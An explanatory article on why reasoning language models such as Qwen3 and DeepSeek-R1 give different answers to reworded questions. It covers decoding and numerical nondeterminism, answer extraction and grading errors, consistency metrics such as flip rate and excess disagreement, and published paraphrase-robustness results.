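# Why Reasoning Language Models Change Their Answers When a Question Is Reworded

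## From a question to a recorded answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working text, called a trace, before it answers a question. Examples include OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 family. These models solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, yet they can give different final answers to two questions that mean the same thing. An experimenter sees the difference only after the model has read the question, worked through it and stated an answer, and a program has found that answer in the text and marked it right or wrong. Rewording the question can disturb any of these steps, and a fault at any step can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

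Here is a small problem in two wordings.

> Wording A: Janet collects 16 eggs a day. She eats 3 for breakfast, bakes 4 into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each. How many dollars does she earn a day from the eggs?

> Wording B: Each day Janet collects 16 eggs and sells, at $2 apiece, all but the 3 she eats for breakfast and the 4 she bakes into muffins. What are her daily earnings from the eggs, in dollars?

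The answer to both is 18, since 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. The problem is modeled on an item in GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released the set as a test for language models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They attributed its difficulty mainly to interpreting the question properly and reasoning through the steps.

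### The trace and the stated answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (151,669 tokens for Qwen3). The decoding software picks one token and adds it to the text, which becomes the model's input for the next step. The question stays in that input throughout, so its wording can influence every later token in both the working and the answer.

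*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the output as two phases. The model first writes its trace between an opening and a closing marker, then writes a response. For the eggs, the trace might add 3 and 4, subtract 7 from 16, double the result, recheck the subtraction and settle on 18. The response usually repeats a short solution before the final answer, as *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) notes, so it tends to contain several other numbers too. The stated answer is the answer given in the response, and the answer step is the part of generation that turns a finished trace into a stated answer. The answer step is ordinary token-by-token generation, so the stated answer isn't guaranteed to match the number the trace reached.

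Even before reasoning models existed, it was clear that language models are much more accurate when they work through a problem before answering. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to output only the answer, without a worked solution, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Their models learned from solutions written by people, but the long reasoning traces of current models come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this process for an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers sampled 16 outputs for each question and scored them equally on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was inside the required markers. Training then favoured outputs that scored above the average for that question. During training, accuracy on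 a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so a correct answer earned the same amount whether its trace was muddled or clean. However, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team filtered the data for the first stage of reasoning training to remove responses whose thinking and summary disagreed. Such mismatches were presumably common enough to be worth filtering.

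### Greedy decoding, sampling and the reasoning switch

The decoding software can pick the next token in two main ways. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit every time. Sampling draws a token at random, with probabilities computed from the logits:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature. A lower temperature favours the most likely token more strongly. If one token is twice as likely as another at T = 1, it is about 3.2 times as likely at T = 0.6. The software can also restrict the draw to the k most likely tokens (top-k) or to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total (top-p). The Qwen Team evaluated Qwen3's reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95.

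Greedy decoding removes random sampling from the comparison of wordings A and B, but it has two drawbacks. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) cites advice against using it on models with long traces, and samples at a temperature of 0.7 instead. Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee the same output twice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B under five batch conditions, with the prompt processed either alone or alongside others. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the run-alone version at token 58, while the outputs from the other batches matched that version. A single sweep like this is enough to show that divergence can happen, but provides little evidence of how often it does.

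A model can give different answers to identical text because of rounding. Computers store logits with limited precision, and the order of the arithmetic depends on the hardware and the batch, so the rounding can differ between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the top two tokens are often nearly tied in reasoning models, so a tiny rounding difference can decide between them. A changed token then becomes part of the input for every token after it. Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same 2024 competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% at a common low-precision setting, but hardly varied at a higher-precision one. The wording may therefore not be the cause of a different answer to wording B, and experimenters need a repeat baseline, the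 rate at which answers change when they rerun the identical text.

Some models let the user turn reasoning off. In Qwen3, a flag in the user's message or an empty thinking block at the start of the output makes the model go straight to its response. Users can also limit the length of the trace. At the limit, the software cuts the trace off and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. The Qwen Team reports that it never explicitly trained the model to answer from an incomplete trace. Researchers use a similar method to obtain a forced answer, which shows what a model would say partway through its trace. *HRBench* (2026) treats all these controls as ways to set a token budget for the reasoning before the answer.

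Comparing a model with reasoning on and off does not cleanly isolate the effect of the trace, even though the underlying model is the same. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3 and other open models with a reasoning switch still show reasoning-like behaviour when reasoning is off. A model in that mode may do some of its working in the response, where an experimenter who looks only for a trace will miss it.

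### Extraction and grading

Software then has to find the answer in the response (extraction) and compare it with the reference answer (grading). The result is the recorded answer, and every statistic about changed answers depends on it.

*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) describes a typical procedure for extracting answers. A program first looks for the answer marker that the prompt asked for. If there is none, it looks for boxed expressions, numerical values and concluding phrases. A response counts as a wrong answer if the program extracts something that doesn't match the reference, as an extraction failure if the program finds no usable answer, and as a hard failure if the run crashed, timed out or returned nothing. Extraction failures and hard failures lower the accuracy score, though neither shows that the model got the problem wrong.

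Grading also has to allow for differences in how the same answer is written. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) prints two models' solutions to the egg problem, one with "$18" in its final box and the other with "18". A program that compared only the characters would mark one of them wrong. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) takes the answer that appears after the reasoning, parses it as mathematics, and tests for equivalence if the strings don't match. Alternatively, a second language model can compare the extracted answer with the reference and return 1 or 0. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares this approach with fixed rules.

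Extraction rules differ between studies, even on the same benchmark. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a number after four hash signs, then a boxed number, then a number after "the answer is", and finally takes the last standalone number. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses a single pattern that captures a number directly after "answer is", "equals" or an equals sign. Loose rules can capture a number that the model did not give as its answer. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) warns that its own rules might do this, although a manual check of every item found no such error.

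### What counts as a paraphrase

A paraphrase rewords a question while keeping both its meaning and its correct answer. "Janet collects 12 eggs, eats 3 and sells the rest at $2 each" also comes to 18, but it is a different problem, so it isn't a paraphrase. When a model gives two paraphrases different answers, the pair is called a flip.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from cues such as reordering clauses, swapping in synonyms or adopting a polite tone. They discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, measured against the shorter text. To check that the meaning had stayed the same, they had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the two versions asked for the same thing and a separate model test whether each implied the other. On about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with this pipeline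 between 92% and 98% of the time, and agreement was lowest on GSM8K. A few of the answer changes recorded on GSM8K may therefore be correct answers to questions whose meaning had changed. A stricter filter with two judges raised agreement on GSM8K to about 98% and did not change the main pattern of results.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) studied everyday inference in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* and deliberately used a looser standard than equal meaning. A rewording had to keep the correct label, contradict nothing in the context and fit the same situation. For a broken phone lanyard, they accepted "split and frayed" in place of "ripped or torn" but rejected a version about wear on the phone's screen.

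Several other alterations leave the answer at 18 and often appear in the same discussions:

- Renaming turns Janet into Omar and eggs into lemons, or x into y in an equation. The arithmetic survives, but with new people or objects the story is no longer the same.
- A change of number format writes "sixteen" for 16 or "200 cents" for $2. The quantities are equal, though the cents add a conversion that the original did not require.
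- Reordering might put the price before the number of eggs. This can be a perfectly good paraphrase, and Faghih and colleagues use it as one. It can also go wrong, because "the rest" has to follow the things it is the rest of.
- An irrelevant clause, such as "her neighbour keeps 5 geese", adds information, so the result is not a paraphrase. It tests whether the model can leave a number out.
- New answer instructions, such as a request to put the number in a box, leave the problem alone and change the form of the response, and so what the extraction software has to find.

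Getting the geese example wrong doesn't show that a model is sensitive to paraphrase, and results from one kind of change don't carry over to another. Faghih and colleagues cite earlier work in which formatting changes alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points, while their own paraphrases typically changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points. The two figures come from different models and tasks, but the gap is reason enough to treat the tests separately.

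### Four ways to get the eggs wrong

Suppose a model answers wording A correctly and the software records 18. On wording B the software records something else.

The model may have misread the question by taking "all but the 3 … and the 4" to mean that the 3 and the 4 are the eggs for sale. It then computes 7 × 2 = 14, with no arithmetic error.

The model can also read the question correctly but make a mistake in its working. It might add 3 and 4 to get 6, calculate that 10 eggs are left to sell, and answer 20. Phan and colleagues inserted this error into a model's trace for the original egg problem.

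A misstatement comes later, when the model writes its response. For example, the trace reaches 18, but the response says that Janet earns $9 a day, giving the number of eggs instead of the money. Phan and colleagues saw the reverse in the run with the planted error, where the trace wrongly concluded $20 and the response correctly stated $18. A correct trace followed by a wrong answer seems to be uncommon in ordinary runs. It made up less than 1% of cases for each of the four models that Phan and colleagues checked on two mathematics benchmarks.

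Finally, the software may record the wrong answer even when the model's response is correct, as in "16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, which bring in $18." The single pattern from *Brevity Constraints*, applied as printed, captures the 9 after the equals sign. The ordered rules from *In LLM Reasoning* would find no earlier match and record the last standalone number, 18, so the two studies would score the same response differently.

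| What went wrong on wording B | Trace ends at | Stated answer | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Slip in the reasoning | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Misstatement | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Extraction error | 18 | 18 | 9 |

Each fault needs a different fix. An extraction error needs a better pattern and a second pass over the saved responses, and retraining the model would be wasted effort. For a misstatement, an experimenter could take the answer from the trace, or a developer could train the model so that its trace and response agree. A calculator can prevent an arithmetic slip, and Cobbe and colleagues gave their models one. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer also helps with slips. This method raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the competition problems from 77.9% to 86.7%. It would not fix a misreading that recurs in every run, because the most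 common answer would still be 14. A model that misreads the question this consistently needs to understand the wording better, perhaps through training on more varied phrasings.

The two 9s in the table show that the recorded answer alone isn't enough to identify the right repair. It is safer to work backward from the recorded answer than forward from the question. Someone who starts from the question might decide that "all but" had confused the model, and build a theory of how it reads on what was really a fault in a search pattern. If the saved response gives 18, the error lies in extraction and the inquiry can stop. If the response gives 9, the next thing to check is the trace, and a trace that ends at 18 points to the answer step. It makes sense to ask about the model's reasoning or its reading of the question only if the trace itself ends on a wrong number.

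The hardest part is telling whether the model misunderstood the question or made a mistake in working out the answer. Srikanth and colleagues compare this to a child who gets a word problem about 7 + 7 wrong. The teacher can't tell from the answer whether the child misunderstood the story or can't add. A trace gives the experimenter more evidence than an answer alone. If the trace has Janet selling 3 + 4 eggs, that suggests a misreading. But the models with planted errors often stated the right answer after a trace that ended on a wrong one, so a trace can leave out some of what produced the answer. Even a trace that seems to show only a slip in the working therefore doesn't prove that the model understood the question.

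## Measuring answer changes and separating wording from chance

A model can change its answer even when the text stays the same. An experimenter should therefore count the answer changes and estimate how many would have happened without rewording before looking for the step where they arose. The same model can look steady or erratic depending on which common measure the experimenter uses.

### Counting the changes

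Suppose a model answers three problems, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases.

| Problem (correct answer) | Answer to the original | Answers to the paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs (18) | 18 | 18, 18, 14, 18 |
| Trains (7) | 7 | 5, 5, 7, 5 |
| Paint (40) | 35 | 40, 40, 40, 40 |

The model gets two of the three originals and 8 of the 12 paraphrases right, so its accuracy is two thirds on both. Pairing each original with its paraphrases gives 12 pairs, and the answers differ in 8 of them, so the flip rate (the share of pairs with different answers) is also two thirds. Comparing only the averages would miss these changes, because four of the flips go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right.

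Faghih and colleagues use several measures that apply to a whole set of wordings. Their mismatch rate is the share of problems on which the model's answer to the original wording differs from its most common answer in the set. Trains and paint are mismatches here, but eggs isn't, because a single 14 doesn't change the most common answer. They also report the share of sets with at least two conflicting answers (all three here), the share of problems the model gets right on at least one wording (also all three), and the share it gets right on every wording (none). They take success on at least one wording as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge, since a lucky guess at a free-form answer is unlikely. They use success on every wording to measure what users can rely on.

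Some of these measures depend heavily on how many wordings the experimenter tries. If a model has an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, it will get every wording right 77% of the time when there are five, but only 60% of the time when there are ten. The model is equally reliable in both cases, so such scores aren't comparable between sets of different sizes.

The measured rate of answer changes also depends on how answers are labeled. Software that records only right or wrong treats 14 and 20, both wrong answers to the egg problem, as the same result, while software that compares the numbers counts them as different. For Qwen3-0.6B with reasoning off, Faghih and colleagues estimate that the answers to two wordings of a GSM8K problem differ in correctness with probability 0.23 and in value with probability 0.42. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the probabilities are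 0.08 and 0.09. They are closer because the model is nearly always right and so gives few wrong answers that could differ from each other.

### Two models with 80% accuracy

Srikanth and colleagues wanted a measure that would separate models with the same accuracy. Their paraphrastic consistency is the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

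consistency = mean of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] over all problems.

A model that is always right on 80% of problems and always wrong on the rest has a consistency of 1, because every θ is 1 or 0. A model that is right on 80% of the wordings of every problem has the same accuracy, but its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the lowest possible value at that accuracy. Most models fall between these two. For example, a model that is right on every wording of 60% of problems, and on half the wordings of the other 40%, also has an accuracy of 80%, and its consistency is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

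The minimum possible consistency rises with accuracy. At 99% accuracy it is about 0.98, so a strong model will look consistent almost regardless of how it responds to rewording.

The same quantities also split the variance of a right-or-wrong score, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at 80% accuracy, into two parts. The first is variation between problems, since some are harder than others. The second is variation among paraphrases of the same problem, which equals the mean of θ(1 − θ). Srikanth and colleagues attribute this second part to paraphrasing. It is 0 for the first model above, 0.16 for the second and 0.10 for the third, or 0%, 100% and 62.5% of the total.

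Attributing a changed answer to rewording works only if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. A model that samples can also change its answer by chance. If it had an 80% chance of answering correctly on each run, whatever the wording, two runs would both be right or both be wrong only 68% of the time. This would lower its consistency score even though the wording had no effect.

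### Subtracting the repeat baseline

Excess disagreement corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x to wording A, and q(x) the probability that it gives answer x to wording B. Two independent runs, one on each wording, give the same answer with probability Σ p(x)q(x), so they disagree with probability

D = 1 − Σ p(x)q(x).

Two runs on wording A disagree with probability 1 − Σ p(x)², and two runs on wording B with probability 1 − Σ q(x)². The mean of these is the repeat baseline for the pair:

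R = 1 − ½ Σ p(x)² − ½ Σ q(x)².

Subtracting one from the other gives

D − R = ½ Σ [p(x)² − 2p(x)q(x) + q(x)²] = ½ Σ [p(x) − q(x)]².

This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the model has the same distribution of answers under both wordings.

Suppose the model has only two possible answers to the egg problem, 18 and 14, and gives 18 with probability 0.9 on wording A and 0.6 on wording B. A run on A and a run on B agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so they disagree with probability 0.42. Two runs on the same wording disagree with probability 0.18 for A and 0.48 for B, an average of 0.33. The excess is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09, so nearly four fifths of the raw disagreement would have occurred without any rewording.

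Because the differences are squared, a large effect can look small on this scale. Accuracy fell by 30 points in the example, but the excess is only 9 points. The excess measures how much more often answers differ when the wording changes, and it is worth reporting alongside the accuracy on each wording.

To estimate the excess, an experimenter has to run each wording several times. Five runs of each wording give 25 pairs across the wordings and 10 pairs within each one, and the shares of these pairs that disagree are unbiased estimates of D and R, respectively. Putting the observed answer shares into the squared formula overestimates the excess on average, because random variation makes the shares differ even when the true probabilities don't. For example, if there are two possible answers and a model has an 80% chance of success on both wordings, five runs per wording would give an average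 apparent excess of 0.064 when the true value is zero. Comparing pairs can produce a negative estimate for a single question, so the useful figure is the average over many questions.

Grading answers only as right or wrong can hide a change. If a model gives the correct answer, 18, half the time on both wordings, but its errors are all 14 on one and all 20 on the other, its accuracy is identical. The formula then gives an excess of zero when comparing correctness, but 0.25 when comparing the answers' values. Such a shift would suggest that the wordings lead to different mistakes.

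### What greedy decoding leaves in

If greedy decoding makes the model give the same answer every time it sees a given wording, the repeat baseline is zero and one run per wording is enough. Faghih and colleagues use greedy decoding and run each wording only once.

Greedy decoding turns a near-tie into a complete change of answer. Suppose the choice between 18 and 14 comes down to one token, and the probability of 18 is 0.51 on wording A and 0.49 on wording B, with 14 taking the rest. Greedy decoding gives 18 every time on A and 14 every time on B, so the excess disagreement is 1. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would give an excess of 0.02² = 0.0004. A flip under greedy decoding therefore doesn't show whether the rewording caused a serious misunderstanding or a tiny shift in probability, and a long trace contains many near-ties.

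Rounding differences can also change the answer, even when the text is fixed. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary from run to run. It tested 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies, ranging from a direct prompt to tree search, on six tasks, and ran each combination 30 times. For some of the strategies, it also varied the temperature and found that the spread of scores was about as wide at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. Better prompts and answer parsers raised the scores without narrowing the spread.

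They suggest that the remaining variation could come from how a provider batches requests, differences in its hardware, or how a model routes tokens among its specialised sub-networks, but they tested none of these. Some of the strategies also include random steps. The experiment is good evidence that temperature 0 doesn't make a whole system repeatable, but weaker evidence about how much one model's output varies when a single greedy run is repeated.

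Their breakdown of the variance is more informative for rewording studies. About three quarters of the variation in scores came from the task, the system, the individual question and their interactions. About 1% came from whole-run effects, where one repeat did better overall than another. The remaining variation, about a quarter of the total, should mostly come from the same system getting different results on the same question across repeats. Repeating a test can therefore change many individual results while leaving the average almost unchanged. Rewording studies often find the same pattern, which doesn't by itself show that the wording caused the changes.

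*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) indicates the size of the repeat baseline for reasoning models. Ku ran eight models five times each on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8% of the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 94.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces did so on 35.3%. When five answers aren't unanimous, at least 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, so the chance that two identical runs differ is at least 2.9% for GPT-5 and 26% for the small model.

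Ku also shuffled the answer choices, which changed whether the small model was right on 308 questions, or 30%. The changes were almost equally split between gains and losses, and Ku concludes that the model was responding randomly rather than reacting to the position of the answers. An even split doesn't prove that by itself, as the examples of the eggs, trains and paint show. But rerunning the same text would have changed at least 26% of the answers, so shuffling seems to have added little.

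Small test sets make it even easier to mistake chance for an effect. On a newer test of 77 questions, an 8-billion-parameter model of the same type scored 53.2% with a minimal prompt and 70.1% with an instruction to reply with only a letter. A significance test across the three prompts that Ku tried gave p = 0.010. On the 1,037 questions, however, the scores for those two prompts were 63.2% and 62.7%. Ku changed the instructions and the order of choices rather than paraphrasing the questions, but the same mistake is possible when the question itself is reworded.

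### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues report the broadest paraphrase results. They tested 13 models: four from OpenAI's GPT family, two Llamas, Qwen2.5-7B and six sizes of Qwen3. They ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning both on and off. The questions were sampled from two factual-knowledge sets, SimpleQA (1,129 questions) and TruthfulQA (511), and two mathematics sets, GSM8K (989) and MATH-500 (152). Each question had several paraphrases that had passed the automatic checks, with an average of 8.4 per question on GSM8K.

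Average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 points, but answers to individual questions were much less stable. With reasoning off, the mismatch rate reached 23.3%, and up to 47.6% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

On the factual sets, software labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A move between any two labels counts as a mismatch, so some mismatches don't change whether the model got the question right. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original TruthfulQA questions and by majority vote, with a mismatch rate of 23.1%. The published percentages imply that 22 of its 385 questions went from correct to incorrect or not attempted, and 22 went the other way. The other 45 mismatches were moves between incorrect and not attempted.

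Reasoning made the models' answers more consistent on three of the four benchmarks. The table gives Faghih and colleagues' mismatch rates, in percent, with reasoning off and then on.

| Qwen3 size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 |
| 1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
| 4B | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
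| 8B | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 |
| 14B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 |
| 32B | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 |

On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six model sizes. No Qwen3 model got more than 5% of these questions right with or without reasoning, so the mismatches are mostly differences in whether the model attempts an answer. Reasoning may help when a model can work out the answer and do little when the answer is an obscure fact it hasn't learned, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

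On mathematics, the larger reasoning models rarely switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Among GSM8K problems that models of 4B and above answered correctly in the original wording, the majority answer across wordings was wrong for 2.2% to 2.5%. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on answered all 137 original problems correctly, but its majority answer across wordings was wrong for 3 of them. With numbers this small, a few of the changes could easily come from numerical noise, and there is no way to tell without repeat runs. The Qwen Team's evaluations used sampling, so results from greedy decoding may not describe how these models behave in ordinary use.

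Another weakness of the comparison between modes is that the reasoning-on results often cover fewer questions. For Qwen3-8B, the number falls from 1,042 to 813 on SimpleQA and from 382 to 262 on TruthfulQA, but barely changes on GSM8K (962 and 965). Faghih and colleagues don't explain the drop. On the factual sets, a likely cause is their grading rule, which accepts a label only when at least three of four judge models agree, including both GPT judges. If long reasoning led to responses that were harder to classify, more questions would drop out. This is an inference, and it can't explain the smaller losses on the mathematics sets, where, for example, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 938 to 873 questions on GSM8K.

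The missing questions could affect the comparison between modes. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B had about 60 mismatches among 382 questions with reasoning off and 21 among 262 with it on. If a third of the 120 missing questions had been mismatches, the two modes would have tied. Questions that the judges can't agree on may well be less stable than average, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning on the factual sets could come from removing them. The GSM8K comparison is safer for most model sizes because the two modes have similar question totals.

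### Could faulty paraphrases explain the losses?

On GSM8K, nearly every model, weak or strong, loses between 3 and 6 points of average accuracy on the paraphrases. Reasoning barely changes this, as the six Qwen3 models lose 4.4 to 6.3 points with reasoning off and 4.3 to 5.6 with it on. If difficulty with language caused these losses, the best models should lose much less, so the cause may be something else.

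Faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern, because even the best model is marked wrong when it correctly solves a paraphrase whose answer has changed. On GSM8K, human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of pairs. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on scored 95.9% on the originals and lost 4.8 points on the paraphrases, so faults in about 5% of the paraphrases would be enough to explain the whole loss. Faults could be that common if the annotators rejected the paraphrase in most of the 7.6% of pairs where they disagreed with the checks.

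This is an inference from the published totals, and Faghih and colleagues do not draw it. The majority-vote results are consistent with it. For most models, majority-vote accuracy falls much less than average accuracy, as it would if answers to the good paraphrases in a set outvoted answers to one or two bad ones. But occasional genuine mistakes by the model would produce the same pattern. Weaker models also seem to lose more accuracy than faulty paraphrases alone would predict. A 5% fault rate would lower Llama-3-8B's original accuracy of 77.8% by about 4 points, but it fell by 6.4.

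The best available reply is the stricter check with two judges, which left the main pattern of results intact but affected individual models unevenly. With GPT-5 as the second judge, GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% and GPT-4.1's from 3.1% to 2.0%. Llama-3-8B's fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%, and Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. Bad paraphrases may therefore have caused a large share of the few mismatches in strong models, while the instability of weak models is real or at least has another cause. The original question remains open because the check reports changes in majority-vote accuracy, not the average loss of 3 to 6 points. The check also includes no Qwen3 model with reasoning on.

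Faulty paraphrases most distort the share of problems that a model gets right on every wording, because one is enough to spoil a set. If 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty and the faults were independent, about half of all sets of 8.4 paraphrases would contain at least one. The stricter check cut the disagreement with annotators to about 2.3%. Even at that rate, about 16% of sets would contain a faulty paraphrase, given the 7.3 paraphrases per question that survived the GPT-5 version of the check.

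The published values for this measure also conflict. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, Faghih and colleagues report 72.8% in one table and 89.1% in another. The lower value fits their other results better. The model was right on at least one wording of 97.7% of problems, so the higher value would mean that only 8.6% of problems had mixed results. Two randomly chosen wordings of a mixed problem can differ in correctness at most half the time, so the average disagreement could be no higher than 0.043, but the reported average is 0.08. However, 72.8% is a poor estimate of what users can rely on if many of the sets of wordings contain a question with a different answer.

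### Making answers steadier

A model that answers a question correctly in some wordings but not others might do better if it considers several wordings. Faghih and colleagues tested this with seven models on part of SimpleQA. Each model wrote paraphrases of the question and then gave one final answer in the same response, so there was no vote among separate answers. The share of correct answers rose for six of the seven models.

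Most of the gain in correct answers came with many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5-turbo went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. The share of its attempted answers that were correct fell from 19% to 15%. Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose by 1.3 percentage points and its wrong answers by 28. GPT-4.1 was the clearest exception, improving from 39.4% to 41.8% correct with almost no increase in wrong answers. Writing paraphrases seems to have made most of the other models more willing to guess.

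Training is another option. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, fine-tuned three small models on examples that required them to restate a multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still correct. To measure the result, Choi gave each model three wordings of every question, with the choices in eight different orders, and computed its accuracy on each wording. The score, XParaCon, is

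XParaCon = −log₂(mean standard deviation of the three accuracies).

An increase of 1 means the average spread has halved. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 2.186 to 2.629, so its average spread fell from about 0.22 to 0.16. The other two models also improved on these questions. On mathematics, only Qwen3-4B improved in both consistency and accuracy. Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy dropped from 73.8% to 68.5%, while Mistral-7B became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

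XParaCon compares accuracies rather than answers, so a model that is wrong on every wording has no spread. That helps explain how the untrained Mistral-7B, with 34.4% accuracy in mathematics, scored higher on XParaCon than Llama, with 73.8%. The choice of questions also put Llama in particular at a disadvantage, because Choi kept only those where Llama got every order of the choices right for one or two of the three wordings. In the same test, DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller spread than most other models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't have a reasoning mode, was more consistent than DeepSeek-R1 on both types of question.

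### A small test of 2026 models

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 moral dilemmas, including ten that each came in two equivalent wordings. Each model was tested with reasoning on and off, except that Gemini 3 Flash used its lowest available setting for "off". Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both wordings of all ten dilemmas with reasoning off, and of nine with it on. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were consistent on nine in both modes, and Qwen3.5-397B on all ten.

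These figures are encouraging but very imprecise, with a margin of roughly 20 percentage points either way. They also concern dilemmas without a correct answer, so they are weak evidence about correct-to-wrong flips in mathematics. Madur repeated every scenario three times, and the verdict varied between repeats on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. At the upper end of that range, one or two of the 20 texts in the paraphrase test would be expected to vary between repeats even without rewording, so a single flipped pair may be due to chance. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Qwen3.5 was the only model whose verdicts agreed on all ten pairs both with and without reasoning, so its agreement can't be credited to its long reasoning traces.

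## Errors in extracting and grading the answer

The software that extracts and grades answers can record a flip when both responses state the same answer, if it misreads only one of them. If it misreads a share e of correct responses, independently for each wording, it will record a flip in 2e(1 − e) of the pairs where both answers are right. At 5%, that is 9.5% of pairs. A rate of about 4% would be enough to produce all of the 8% disagreement in correctness that Faghih and colleagues estimated for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, though this doesn't mean their grading was that inaccurate.

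### How each method finds an answer

A rule that looks for a marker, such as GSM8K's four hash signs, finds nothing if the response to wording B ends with "Janet earns $18". A search for a boxed answer also fails if the box is missing. If a response boxes both the 9 eggs and the $18, the search can return the wrong number, depending on whether it takes the first box or the last.

A rule that takes the last number in a response as the answer doesn't need a marker to locate it. The rule correctly extracts 18 from "Janet earns $18", but it wrongly extracts 9 from "Janet earns $18 by selling 9 eggs".

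*Inference for Reasoning Models* scored the same stored Qwen3-8B responses to 1,319 GSM8K problems with three rules for extracting the answer. Accuracy was 90.37% with the last-number rule, 87.87% with the hash-sign rule, and 54.59% with a loose rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign. The loose rule often captured a number from the middle of the working. The hash-sign rule missed some correct answers because the response continued after the marker.

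The software also has to convert the characters into a number. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek, where seventeen thousand five hundred is written as 17.500 and three and a half as 3,5. Their software deleted commas and treated the full stop as a decimal point, so it converted these to 17.5 and 35. The error affected only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers in one model's results. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes the same assumption about the decimal point in a public script for a multilingual version of GSM8K.

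For multiple-choice questions, the software searches the model's output for an option letter. *ABCD* (2026) tries several patterns in order, starting with "answer is", and takes the last match for whichever pattern succeeds. Most models matched the "answer is" pattern in over 95% of their outputs. Pattern matching is much less reliable for some other models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that it failed on at most 3.6% of Gemma-3-27B's responses on any of six benchmarks, but on 47.4% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's responses on one of them.

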